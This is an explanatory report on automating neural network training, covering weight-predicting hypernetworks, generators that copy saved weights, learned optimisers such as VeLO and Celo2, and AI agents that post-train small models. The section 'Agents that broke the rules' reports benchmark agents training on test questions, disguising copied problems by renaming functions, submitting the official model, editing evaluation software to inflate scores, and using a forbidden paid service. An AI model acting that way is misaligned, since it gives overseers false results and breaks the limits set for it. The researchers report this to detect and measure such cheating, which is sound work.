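Let all four weights be 0.5, the input 1 and the target 1. The output is 0.5, and the slope of the squared error is −0.5 for both *u*₁ and *u*₂, so gradient descent changes them by the same amount. The same holds for *v*₁ and *v*₂. The two units stay identical after every step, whatever data the network receives, so together they can do no more than one unit could. Random initialisation avoids this because no two units start out the same. Knyazev and colleagues therefore added random noise on the scale of 0.00001 to all of GHN-3's predicted weights before fine-tuning. The noise is too small to affect accuracy noticeably,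 but it allows identical units to become different during fine-tuning.

Copying predicted weights to fill wide layers may also lower accuracy before any fine-tuning. Knyazev and colleagues tested a variant of the smallest standard GHN-3 in which they enlarged the block of predicted weights from 64×64 to 256×256 channels, so wide layers needed up to 16 times fewer copies. Average accuracy on the 900 generated networks rose from 17.5% to 21.3%. The larger block also made the predictor over five times bigger, so size may account for part of the gain. A GHN-3 of similar size reached 22.4% with a smaller block, using its extra weights for deeper graph layers and longer node lists.

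### Designs outside the training set

Predictors trained on one collection of designs do worse on others, but how much worse depends on the difference. The following are average top-1 accuracies on ImageNet for the generated test networks:

| Test networks | GHN-3, no training | One pass from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 29.8% | 17.7% |
| Wide | 26.8% | 18.9% |
| Deep | 28.8% | 9.1% |
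| Dense | 26.2% | 16.8% |
| BN-free | 15.1% | 3.2% |

GHN-3 loses 3 points on wide networks, although ordinary training does slightly better on them than on the rest. Its accuracy halves on networks without batch normalisation, though they are even harder for ordinary training. Both drops are much smaller than the fall to 1.7% on the PyTorch networks.

GHN-3 can fail because its input leaves out a network's activation function, the fixed formula that the network applies to each value. Most of the networks for which GHN-3's weights were a worse start than random weights contain squeeze-and-excitation layers, which strengthen some channels and weaken others according to their averages over the whole image. DeepNets-1M includes these layers, so the cause was not obvious. Knyazev and colleagues traced it, for EfficientNet-B0, to the activation function inside the layer. The training architectures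 use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, while the PyTorch version of EfficientNet-B0 uses a smoother function called SiLU. When they replaced SiLU with ReLU and trained for one pass, accuracy rose from 22.2% to 32.0% with GHN-3's weights as the start and fell from 24.6% to 23.3% with random weights. With GHN-3's weights, a similar change to a vision transformer raised accuracy from 8.5% to 11.5%, again overtaking the random start.

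These tests show that a small mismatch can cancel the benefit of prediction. Knyazev and colleagues suggest training the predictor on more varied architectures. That may not be enough for SiLU, because the graphs in DeepNets-1M leave out activation functions, so two networks that differ only in their activation function have the same graph and get the same weights. The graphs would also have to record the activation function.

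Rare features cause trouble even within the training distribution. GHN-2 sets many weights close to zero in convolutions with grids of 5×5 or larger, and Knyazev and colleagues suspect that the much more common 3×3 and 1×1 grids bias it.

The evidence on depth is mixed. GHN-3 loses only 1 point on the deep generated networks, whereas the Universal Hypernetwork apparently failed on a network deeper than any in its training set. Knyazev and colleagues also predicted weights for ResNet-1000, which has over 400 million. After one pass of training, the network reached 23.1% when it started from GHN-3's weights and 21.0% when it started from random ones. With three runs of each, that difference could be due to chance. The lead after one pass was about 14 points for ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, so prediction does no harm at extreme depth but loses most of its benefit.

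A new dataset is a larger change than any of these, and it requires a new predictor.

### Many weight settings, one network

Before comparing the trained layers in the distance table, Knyazev and colleagues had to match up the layers' channels, because hidden units have no natural order. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer with 10 hidden units can therefore be ordered in 3,628,800 equivalent ways.

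This makes saved weights awkward to learn from. Suppose a network has two hidden units with ReLU:

output = *v*₁ × ReLU(*u*₁ × *x*) + *v*₂ × ReLU(*u*₂ × *x*)

One training run ends with *u*₁ = 1, *u*₂ = −1, *v*₁ = 3 and *v*₂ = 1. Another ends with the two units swapped, so *u*₁ = −1, *u*₂ = 1, *v*₁ = 1 and *v*₂ = 3. The two networks give the same output for every input, such as 3 when *x* = 1. But averaging their weights gives *u*₁ = *u*₂ = 0 and *v*₁ = *v*₂ = 2, and that network outputs 0 for every input. A generator trained to match saved weights can therefore produce a useless network if it settles on values between those of two good ones. To avoid this, it has to learn that the two settings are equivalent, or learn each possible order separately.

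A predictor trained on task loss, such as GHN-2, has an easier problem because the loss depends only on the target network's outputs, which are the same for every order of the units. GHN-2 can use any one order for all its targets, so this symmetry probably doesn't explain the gap between GHN-2 and ordinary training.

### Generators that copy saved networks

The generators that do learn from saved networks have produced some accurate results, but accuracy alone can't show whether the weights are new. *Generative Modeling of Weights* (Zeng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them. Hyper-Representations compresses saved image classifiers into short codes and generates networks from new codes. The other three use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. G.pt generates classifiers for handwritten digits, and HyperDiffusion generates small networks that each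 represent a 3D shape. P-diff generates image classifiers after learning from 300 versions of a network, saved at consecutive steps of one training run.

For each generated network, Zeng and colleagues found the closest saved one. If a generator produced new solutions, this distance should be similar to the usual distance between separately trained networks. For three of the generators it was smaller:

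| Generator | Saved network to nearest other saved network | Generated network to nearest saved network |
|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Representations | 50.0 | 8.1 |
| G.pt | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| HyperDiffusion | 109.5 | 7.0 |

The distance test doesn't work for P-diff because its saved networks are already nearly identical, so Zeng and colleagues also compared behaviour. For two classifiers, they divided the number of test images that both get wrong by the number that at least one gets wrong. A high value means the two make mostly the same mistakes. For the 3D shapes, they measured the distance between the shapes themselves.

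They then compared the generators with simply adding random noise to a saved network's weights. They chose the amount of noise so that the noisy networks differed from the saved ones about as much as the generated ones did. The noisy networks were often at least as accurate as those from G.pt and Hyper-Representations, and the noisy shapes were about as good as HyperDiffusion's. Only P-diff did better than adding noise. But averaging 16 of the saved networks it was trained on gave about the same accuracy and novelty. P-diff's weights also cluster around the average of its training examples, so it seems to interpolate between them. Averaging works in this case because all 300 training examples come from one run, so their units are in the same order.

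Copying is a known risk for generative models. A classifier can fit its training examples perfectly and still do well on new ones, but a generative model with zero training loss typically just reproduces its examples, according to *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026). In image experiments in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), the share of near-exact copies by the end of training ranged from 1% with the largest training set to 100% with smaller ones. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) also found less copying with more examples, and with a penalty on large weights. Too few examples may explain some of the copying of weights, but G.pt learned from millions of saved networks, collected over tens of thousands of training runs.

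Zeng and colleagues tried several remedies that work for images, including shorter training, smaller generators and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. None made the weights much more novel without making them worse. Narrowing HyperDiffusion tripled the distance between its weights and the saved networks to 22.5, but this was still only a fifth of the distance between separately trained networks, and the resulting shapes were slightly worse. G.pt with fewer layers produced weights as far from the saved networks as separately trained networks are from each other, a distance of 3.7, but the accuracy of its networks fell from 94.0% to 86.6%.

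Zeng and colleagues also tried to teach HyperDiffusion about symmetry by adding reordered copies of the saved networks to its training set. With a single reordering, it no longer produced recognisable shapes. Hyper-Representations had trained with reordered copies from the start, but it still did not treat them as equivalent. When Zeng and colleagues used it to compress and reconstruct a network and its reordered copy, the accuracy of the two results differed by 6 points on average.

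Later work has focused on symmetry. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) puts the units of saved networks into a common order before learning from them. *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) accepts the memorisation finding and points out that this reordering assumes equivalent architectures, which limits its use on mixed collections. It proposes a generator that respects the symmetry by design, so the units need no common order. Handling symmetry well should make saved weights easier to learn from, but it doesn't rule out copying. To answer Zeng and colleagues convincingly, a generator would have to outperform both adding noise to saved weights and averaging them, at the same level of novelty.

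The memorisation finding does not apply directly to graph hypernetworks. Zeng and colleagues distinguish hypernetworks from the methods they tested because hypernetworks learn from performance on a task rather than from a collection of trained networks, so GHN-2 has no trained networks to copy. The finding is more relevant to the adapter generators that learn from trained adapters, and the same comparisons with noise and averages would be a sensible check on them.

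### Learning to train, or storing one solution

A graph hypernetwork can still store a solution that it learned in its own training. Knyazev and colleagues take the similarity of the predicted weights as a sign that graph hypernetworks "store" good parameters to some degree. On this reading, GHN-2 contains one set of image filters for one dataset and rules for resizing and rescaling them. That would explain why GHN-2 keeps a good part of its accuracy even without the graph.

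GHN-2 may instead have learned part of what training does: how to set the layers of a new design so that they work together. Using the graph raises accuracy from 42.2% to 66.9%, which resizing alone can't explain. GHN-2's weights also varied more than those of the version without the graph. Among layers of the same shape on CIFAR-10, the average distance between weights was 0.17 with the graph and 0.01 without it, compared with 0.98 for ordinary training.

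Which reading is right depends partly on what counts as learning to train. Mittal and colleagues describe many kinds of learner with a function *g* that turns a task's training data *D* into weights:

*w* = *g*(*D*; *φ*)

Developers choose *φ* so that the resulting networks do well on other examples from the same task, averaged over many tasks. Gradient descent also turns data into weights, but by a rule that people wrote. GHN-2's formula, *w* = *H*(*a*; *θ*), does not include the dataset *D*, so new photographs or labels would not change the weights it predicts. By this standard, GHN-2 and GHN-3 have learned to adapt the solution of one task to many designs rather than to train, though they adapt it to the surrounding operations as well as to each layer's shape.

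Some of what these predictors have learned may still be useful for other tasks. To find out, researchers could freeze the part of GHN-3 that processes the graph and retrain only the decoder on a new dataset, using perhaps a hundred architectures. If the frozen part contains general knowledge about how layers work together, the new predictor should do well on architectures outside that hundred, and clearly better than a predictor trained from scratch on the same hundred. If it contains only facts about ImageNet, the advantage should be small.

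A stronger experiment would give the predictor labelled examples along with the architecture, train it on many datasets and test it on new ones. Knyazev and colleagues mention feeding data to the predictor as a possible next step. Researchers could then swap the "cat" and "frog" labels in the examples. A system that has learned to train would produce a network that makes the same swap, while a system with a stored solution would produce one that still labels cats as cats. The new network should also outperform the weights stored for the most similar dataset seen in training, and it should improve when the predictor receives more examples. Fehr and Torr's puzzle experiment is a small version of this test with a fixed architecture, and its generated networks solved only 9.1% of the puzzles with unseen rules.

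Using more examples may be the hardest requirement. Mittal and colleagues argue that most amortised learners can process only a limited amount of data at once. They propose refining the result over many small batches, which reintroduces the step-by-step procedure that weight prediction skips.

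## Can an AI system learn the rule for updating weights instead?

An AI system can learn the update rule, but learned rules have not replaced hand-designed ones. A learned optimiser is a network that replaces the hand-written rule. It still trains the target network step by step, often over thousands of steps, whereas weight prediction skips this procedure. Unlike GHN-2 and GHN-3, the same optimiser can train networks on datasets that weren't used to train it. By 2026 the best learned optimisers slightly outperformed hand-designed rules on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but not on one with 1.3 billion.

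### What the optimiser receives

A learned optimiser usually receives earlier slopes as well as the current one, so its update is

new *w* = old *w* − *g*(slope, history; *φ*)

where *φ* again stands for the weights of the small network *g*, and the history is a summary of earlier slopes, often running averages. The hand-written rule is the special case in which *g* is *α* × slope. Meta-training looks for the *φ* that minimises

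average over tasks of [ *L*(*w*₁) + *L*(*w*₂) + … + *L*(*w*_N) ]

Here, a task is an architecture, a dataset and a loss, and *w*₁ to *w*_N are the target's weights after each of *N* steps. These weights all depend on *φ* because *g* computes each change to them.

Unlike GHN-2, a learned optimiser responds to the data through the slopes, so a target trained with the "cat" and "frog" labels swapped would learn the swap. According to Mittal and colleagues, the slopes point directly towards a lower loss but may contain less information about the task than the examples themselves.

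### A rule with a single number

The simplest learned optimiser has one number to learn, the step size *η*. Suppose the target has a single weight *w*, which starts at 1, and the loss is ½*aw*², where *a* sets how steep the loss curve is. The slope is *aw*, so one step gives *w* = 1 − *ηa*. With two training tasks, *a* = 1 and *a* = 2, the summed loss after one step is

½(1 − *η*)² + (1 − 2*η*)²

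This is smallest at *η* = 5/9, or about 0.56. Each step then cuts the loss to 20% of its previous value on the first task and to about 1% on the second.

The rule also works on some steeper tasks. Each step multiplies *w* by 1 − *ηa*, so the loss shrinks when *a* is below 3.6. But at *a* = 10 each step multiplies the loss by about 21, a failure that doesn't show up in the results on the two training tasks. The loss starts at 5, passes 100 after one step and reaches about 2,150 after two.

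A rule that used the history could recover. At *a* = 10 the first slope is 10, and after one step *w* is −4.56 and the slope is −45.6. Dividing the change in slope by the change in weight gives the steepness, 10, and a step size of 1/10 would then take *w* to zero. A network that receives past slopes can learn this kind of correction, but probably only if the steepness varies enough among its training tasks.

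### Why long runs are hard to learn from

To adjust *φ* by gradient descent, the program needs to know how the loss at the end of a run depends on *φ*. The general formula, which Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, set out, contains a product with one factor for every step. In the toy example the factor is 1 − *ηa*, and the effect of *η* on the final weight is

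−*N* × *a* × (1 − *ηa*)^(*N* − 1)

After 100 steps, the size of this number is about 10⁻³³ for *a* = 1 and about 10⁶⁸ for *a* = 10. The first is too small to learn from, and the second would ruin *φ* in a single update. A real network has many directions that differ in steepness, so both problems can occur at once.

One remedy is to learn from short runs. Andrychowicz and colleagues used only 20 steps at a time, according to *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2020). But the best rule for a short run may not be the best for a long one, an error that Metz and colleagues call truncation bias. It occurs even in the toy example, where the best step size is 0.56 for a single step but close to 0.67 for the loss at the end of a long run.

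Evolution strategies avoid the product altogether. The program draws a small random change *ε*, runs the training once with *φ* + *ε* and once with *φ* − *ε*, and compares the results. Over many draws it computes

estimated slope = average of *ε* × [ *L*(*φ* + *ε*) − *L*(*φ* − *ε*) ] / (2*σ*²)

where *σ* is the typical size of *ε* and *L* is now the loss that the resulting training run achieves. This needs no slopes through the run, and the averaging smooths out sudden jumps in the loss. However, every comparison requires two training runs, or at least two long stretches of one, so the method needs a great deal of computing.

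### From thousands of tasks to VeLO

Metz and colleagues used this method in 2020 to meta-train an optimiser on about 6,000 small tasks, using 1,024 multi-core processors in parallel. The tasks included image classifiers and language models, and each took at most a tenth of a second per step. On average, the optimiser did slightly better than Adam, a popular hand-designed rule whose step size was tuned separately for each task. Results varied widely, and hand-designed rules did better on some tasks. Training on more tasks clearly improved the optimiser's results on new ones. When many solutions were equally good, the learned rule moved the weights towards the one with the smallest values, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

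Two years later, much of the same team scaled up the approach in *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), using about 4,000 TPU-months of computing over four weeks (TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks). For each layer of the target, VeLO has a 512-unit network that receives summaries of the layer's weights and slopes, the current loss and the share of the run completed. This network generates the weights of a tiny network, with two layers of four units, that updates the layer's weights one by one. VeLO is therefore also a hypernetwork, but the networks it generates are update rules.

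VeLO's user sets only the number of training steps. Its meta-training minimised the loss at the end of the run instead of the sum over all steps, so the loss can level off or even rise partway through training, and it often drops sharply just before the end. The size of the updates can differ by a factor of a million between layers of the same network. Metz and colleagues say that learned optimisers are often harder to understand than hand-designed ones, so researchers have to study their behaviour from outside.

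On each of 83 small tasks, one run with VeLO beat Adam with a tuned step size. On about half of the tasks, Adam would have needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss. VeLO also beat NAdamW, a variant of Adam, on over 85% of the tasks, even with 1,000 settings of NAdamW tried on each one.

These tasks resembled the ones in VeLO's meta-training, and each took less than an hour on one chip. VeLO did worse on networks with more than about 500 million weights. On a language model with 8 billion weights, its training was unstable and it did worse than an untuned standard optimiser. It also performed poorly on runs of more than 200,000 steps. In one set-up, a simulated four-legged robot whose controller was trained with VeLO only stood still.

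VeLO also depends on starting from random weights, the only starting point used in its meta-training. When Metz and colleagues used it to continue training a network that another optimiser had partly trained, the loss jumped immediately. Weights predicted by GHN-3 would probably cause the same problem, so combining the two methods would require an optimiser meta-trained to start from predicted weights.

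### An independent test of VeLO

Rezk and colleagues tested VeLO on four larger tasks from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes benchmarks. They were ImageNet classification, advertising clicks, medical scans and molecular properties. Each task has one target score for the training data and another for held-out data, and each optimiser has a fixed time to reach them. The comparison included five hand-designed optimisers with default settings:

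| Optimiser | Training targets reached (of 4) | Held-out targets reached (of 4) | ImageNet accuracy, held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 4 | 1 | 69.9% |
| NAdamW | 2 | 2 | 71.4% |
| VeLO, set to all steps | 1 | 3 | 72.9% |
| VeLO, set to 75% of steps | 1 | 3 | 73.2% |

The three Adam-type rules also used step-size schedules that ended at about 75% of the budget, so the last row is the fairest comparison with them.

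VeLO was meta-trained to reach a low training loss, but it did poorly on the training targets and best on held-out data. Rezk and colleagues suspect that this is partly an accident, because several of the tasks are prone to overfitting, and an optimiser that lowers the training loss less can end up with a better network. They conclude that most of the main claims made for VeLO are questionable, but engineers mostly care about held-out accuracy, and VeLO's results on that measure are better than this conclusion suggests.

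The test is stronger evidence against the claim that VeLO needs no tuning. When set to the full number of steps, VeLO reached the training target for molecules but missed the one for advertising clicks, and at 75% of that number the results were reversed. Engineers may therefore have to tune the number of steps for each task.

### Optimisers that train optimisers

A learned optimiser is a network with weights, so another learned optimiser can train it. Metz and colleagues did this in 2020, using their optimiser to train new ones from scratch. They compared this to the point when a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, can first translate its own source code. By 2022 they judged that these early optimisers had not been reliable enough to take over meta-training completely.

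They repeated the experiment with VeLO, whose training tasks already included some learned optimisers. In three small tests that estimated slopes with evolution strategies, VeLO matched or beat Adam in two and diverged in the third. The full-scale test used about 4,000 machines to train a new copy of VeLO's own design. The loss fell at first, then training diverged. VeLO was able to train the simpler 2020 design, which kept improving over three days.

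Metz and colleagues concluded that self-improving optimisers were not feasible at the time. Each generation would also have to perform better than the one before, as with the chains of hypernetworks. The strongest learned optimiser of July 2026, described below, was itself still trained with AdamW, a common version of Adam.

### Cheaper meta-training and larger targets

Since VeLO, researchers have greatly reduced the compute needed for meta-training. Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) meta-trained Celo in 24 hours on one graphics processor and reported that it outperformed tuned hand-designed optimisers on a varied set of unfamiliar tasks. However, Celo did not work on large networks, which its developers later attributed to its learning the schedule of step sizes along with the update rule.

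Its successor requires people to set the step size. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) meta-trained it in 4.5 hours on four collections of images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, with runs of at most 2,000 steps. They then used it to train a language model with 1.3 billion weights, a million times larger than the networks in its meta-training. The rule outperformed both VeLO and a tuned AdamW. In a 50,000-step run on ImageNet, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps.

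Celo2 rescales each update to a standard size before applying the step size. The toy example has a single weight, so rescaling preserves only the update's direction, and every step moves *w* by exactly 0.56. At *a* = 10, *w* goes from 1 to 0.44, then to −0.11, then back to 0.44, and the loss stays below 1 instead of exploding. Moving *w* closer to zero requires a smaller step size later in the run, which the hand-designed schedule provides.

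In a test on a language model with 30 million weights, rescaling lowered the loss on held-out text from 3.96 to 3.81. Varying the scale of the target's weights during meta-training, so that the optimiser trained on a wider range of slopes, lowered the loss from 4.42 to 3.81. A larger update network, with 32 units per layer instead of eight, did slightly worse.

Much of Celo2 is still hand-designed. It uses AdamW for biases and similar weights, and for the rest it uses an operation from Muon, a recent optimiser that is also hand-designed. This operation evens out an update so that a few strong directions don't dominate it. It also makes each training step take about 1.3 times as long, so Celo2 saves time only if it reaches the same result in fewer than 77% of the steps. Celo2 stores about five numbers per weight, including the weight itself, compared with Adam's three.

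The short runs in meta-training remained a weakness. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, point out that each run normally restarts from random weights, so the optimiser is trained mostly on early steps. Their method, ELO, saves the state of a run at its lowest loss and starts most later runs from a saved state. This made meta-training unstable, so they first train the optimiser to imitate the updates of AdamW or Muon, then gradually shift its training to the target's loss.

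ELO takes less than seven hours on one H100 processor. Huang and colleagues tried it with Celo2 and with a simpler update network, and trained two standard designs on ImageNet. The top-1 accuracies were:

| Optimiser | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| Simple network | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| Simple network with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
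| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

The simple network has the same design in both rows, so its gain of 43 points on the vision transformer comes entirely from better meta-training. The best learned optimiser beats AdamW by only 0.3 points on ResNet-50 and 2.4 on the transformer. The learned optimisers also needed more heavily altered training images to avoid overfitting.

On language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, Celo2 with ELO had a lower final loss than both AdamW and Muon. At 1.3 billion weights, Muon did best. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimisers adapt less well to different model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. They suggest adding μP, a way of adjusting training to a network's size that an earlier learned optimiser, μLO, had already used. They also think larger-scale meta-training is crucial, but they lacked the resources to test it.

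*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (October 2026) goes further in one respect. Its optimiser was meta-trained only on 160-step runs but still worked on language tasks for 100,000 steps. It also beat Adam on a small vision transformer. On a network that classifies scientific papers by their citations, it reached a lower training loss than Adam for the same amount of computing, including its own overhead. The main comparison on unfamiliar tasks covers Adam and two versions of SGD, so it doesn't show how the optimiser would do against Muon.

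### Predicting future weights from past ones

Nowcasting lies between weight prediction and learned optimisers. An ordinary optimiser does most of the training, but from time to time a network predicts future weights from recent ones, and training continues from the prediction. NiNo, which Knyazev and colleagues presented in *Accelerating training with neuron interaction and nowcasting networks* (2025), works this way. Like GHN-3, it outputs new weights directly, but its predictions also depend on the training data, because the data shaped the earlier weights it uses as input.

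The toy example shows how this can save steps. With *a* = 1 and a step size of 0.1, *w* goes from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81. The second change is 0.9 times the first. If every later change is 0.9 times the previous one, the remaining changes add up to −0.81, so *w* will end at 0. Three values are enough to predict the solution, while gradient descent alone would take 44 steps to bring *w* below 0.01.

Real weights follow a less regular pattern because the slopes are noisy and the loss curve changes as other weights move, so a prediction far ahead is likely to be wrong. But the ordinary training steps that follow can correct a moderate error, and an engineer can compare the loss before and after a jump and undo a bad one. Nowcasting also avoids the ordering problem that affects generators trained on saved networks, because the hidden units keep their order within a single run.

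### Use in practice

None of these papers reports using a learned optimiser to train a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. The largest model that a learned optimiser successfully trained in these papers has 1.3 billion weights. AI companies keep many details of their training private, so some may use learned optimisers without saying so. But in February 2026, Moudgil and colleagues wrote that learned optimisers had seen little practical use, and expressed hope that theirs would one day be good enough to train large general-purpose models. In July, Huang and colleagues still described hand-designed optimisers as the dominant choice.

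## How much of the training of new models do AI agents already do?

AI agents can already run small training jobs from start to finish, and they write much of the code behind new models at leading AI companies. They have done far worse when researchers gave them an open question instead of a score to improve. In all of this work, people still choose what to train and which results to pursue, and gradient descent still sets the weights.

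### The loop an agent runs

A training agent combines a language model, which writes commands, with a program called a scaffold, which runs the commands and returns the output. The agent repeatedly proposes a change, edits the code or data, launches a training run and uses the result to choose the next change.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes a condensed log of one such job. The agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had ten hours on one H100 processor to make Google's Gemma-3-4B better at completing short Python programs. Gemma-3-4B has about 4 billion weights. The agent received it as a base model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions.

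In a first test, the base model solved none of 20 problems. The agent searched the web for training examples, wrote a training program and added a filter to remove examples that matched the test problems. Its first run, on 203,178 examples, would have taken almost 15 hours but hit a time limit at 38%, leaving the agent about four hours. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and completed a run, but the trained model wouldn't load because a settings file was missing. After the agent downloaded the file, the model solved 28.7% of the problems, and a last run on 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%. The language model's fees were $4.62. A quick estimate of the running time at the start would have saved more than half of the ten hours.

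The agents that Rank and colleagues tested could use any training method, but all relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which is ordinary gradient descent on examples of good answers. Some Claude-based agents added reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and gradient descent makes the correct ones more likely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Otherwise the agents worked on the data and settings, sometimes writing ten versions of the same script.

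### Ten hours to improve a small model

The Gemma job is one of 28 in PostTrainBench, which pairs four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion weights with seven tests. The tests cover school and competition mathematics, science, programming, health advice, creative writing and function calling (writing a correctly formed command for another program). For each job, the agent gets one base model, one test, internet access and ten hours, but no starter code or data. The agent may not train on the test questions or submit a different model.

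The overall score is a weighted average, in which each test's weight is proportional to

1 / (official score − base score)

The official score is that of the versions that the models' makers trained to follow instructions, and the base score is that of the models before such training. Closing the whole gap on any one test therefore adds the same amount, about 6.2 points. The base models score 7.5% overall and the official versions 51.1%, so an agent's result is easiest to read as a share of the distance between them:

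| Agent's language model | Score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.6% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.8% | 60% |

The top three scores are from the original benchmark of March 2026. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists the other two as official results for a revised version with stronger protection against cheating, so the two groups are not strictly comparable. The trend is still steep, since Sonnet 4.5 came out only in September 2025.

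Much of the early gain was easy to get. Base models fail many questions because they answer in the wrong format, and a few worked examples in the prompt raised their score to 18.1% without any training. On the multiple-choice science test, where guessing should give 25%, the base models scored 8.5% and Opus 4.6 brought them to 25.5%. Under the scoring formula, this accounts for 3.8 points of Opus 4.6's overall gain of 15.7. Function calling, where accuracy rose from 1.5% to 75.9%, accounts for another 5.6. On competition mathematics, accuracy rose only from 1.7% to 5.0%, compared with 29.2% for the official versions.

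Rank and colleagues expected that agents could score around 30% just by teaching base models to follow instructions and format their answers, and that further progress would take harder methods such as distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers. Opus 4.8 now scores somewhat above 30%. Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which scored 36.4% in their own tests, used a larger model as a teacher in ten runs. The rules allow this if the teacher runs locally, but someone must already have trained the teacher.

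In *TrainExplorer* (2026), a base model trained by an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol scores 36.5%, still below the 44.8% of the model's official version. The agent-trained version does better at function calling (93.5% against 84.0%) and comes close on science and health, but scores 13.6% in creative writing, against 49.2% for the official version.

The official versions are an imperfect comparison. Companies use thousands of processor-hours for this stage of training, and the agents had at most ten per model. But a company has to produce one model that handles all kinds of tasks, while an agent produces a separate model for each test. Rank and colleagues stress that success on a single test does not mean an agent could build a general assistant.

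The scaffold also affects the result. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% with OpenAI's scaffold and 7.7% with an open-source one. Many agents stopped well before the ten hours were up, so the scores may understate what the same language models could achieve if they worked for longer.

### Agents that broke the rules

In PostTrainBench, another language model checks each run for cheating, and any run it flags gets the base model's score. In an extended round of tests, the checker flagged 23 cases across five agents. Opus 4.6, the best agent in March, had the most, with 12 flags in 84 runs.

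The simplest method was to load the test questions and train on them. Other agents wrote test problems into their scripts and labelled them as synthetic examples. In one case, Opus 4.6 also renamed the functions in the copied problems, which made the copying harder to spot. After repeatedly failing at fine-tuning, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official version of the model it was supposed to train. In an earlier round with simpler instructions, an agent edited the evaluation software to inflate its score.

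Some violations may have been accidents. Rank and colleagues had forbidden agents to create training data with OpenAI's paid service. Early in one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max ruled this out in its written reasoning. About four and a half hours later, after several failed training runs, it used the service anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the limited text the model can process at once.

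Cheating also casts some doubt on a result in the paper's abstract. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version. The same agent trained three of the four base models on the test questions, apparently because those questions are stored online under the label "train". The 89% is valid only if the checker was right to pass that run, and Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the checker can both miss cheating and flag honest runs. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 93.5%, which makes it more plausible that an agent can beat an official version on this one test.

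### Agents trained to train

Most of these agents seem to apply general coding skill. At least two research systems have had specific practice at training other models. Some companies' language models may have had it too, but companies publish little about how they train them.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, a language model that trains itself. SEAL writes a "self-edit", which contains training data and sometimes settings such as the step size, and gradient descent then uses the self-edit to update the model. Reinforcement learning trains SEAL to write self-edits that make the updated model better at its task. In one test, the model had to answer questions about a passage without having the passage in its prompt. Its accuracy was 33.5% after training on the passage itself and 47.0% after training on material that SEAL wrote about it. SEAL's material also worked better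 than material from GPT-4.1.

SEAL is trained to train in the same sense as GHN-2, because its reward is the performance of the resulting network, but its range is narrow. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, whereas SEAL only supplies data and settings to a fixed update procedure. Writing data alone is close to labelling photographs for someone else's training run. In another test, on simplified visual puzzles, SEAL did more of the engineer's work by also choosing the step size and the number of passes through the data.

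Gao and colleagues trained language models to carry out the whole process of training a model. They turned datasets from published papers and an evaluation platform into 281 training tasks and recorded more capable language models working on these tasks. They kept the 324 sessions that avoided common mistakes, such as repeatedly switching methods without examining the errors, and whose final model had measurably improved at the task. Fine-tuning on these sessions raised the PostTrainBench score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion weights, from 13.1% to 30.0%. The score of a 9-billion-weight model rose from 7.7%, about the same as doing no training, to 16.5%.

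Part of the gain came from learning to complete training runs more reliably. Before fine-tuning, the larger model completed at least one run in only 15 of the 28 tasks, and afterwards it did so in all 28. About 35% of the fine-tuned model's changes improved the target model, compared with 21% for GPT-5.5 and 49% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

Both filters seem to matter. Gao and colleagues retrained the larger model on differently filtered sessions and tested it on a shorter benchmark with 12 tasks. The score is the share of the gap to the official version that the agent closes. The model scored 53.3% with both filters, 30.7% when they filtered only for mistakes, and 26.1% when they filtered only for improvement. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because each test has just three tasks, and over half of the lead over the mistakes-only version comes from function calling.

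The fine-tuned model's training depends less directly on results than in SEAL or GHN-2. The model learns to imitate good sessions, and the quality of the networks it trains matters only in choosing those sessions. As with GHN-2, its performance depends on what its training set covers. It does well in school mathematics, science and health, which are well represented among the 281 tasks, but poorly in competition mathematics, where so few recorded attempts had succeeded that it had little to imitate.

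Gao and colleagues compare the specialist model's 30.0% with the 27.8% that GPT-5.5 scored in the same tests. However, they ran GPT-5.5 at medium effort, and they had downloaded useful datasets in advance, including ones that other agents had found. With some help, a narrow specialist has caught up with a general model on this kind of task, but the result doesn't show that it would do as well at other kinds of training.

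### Open questions and measurable ones

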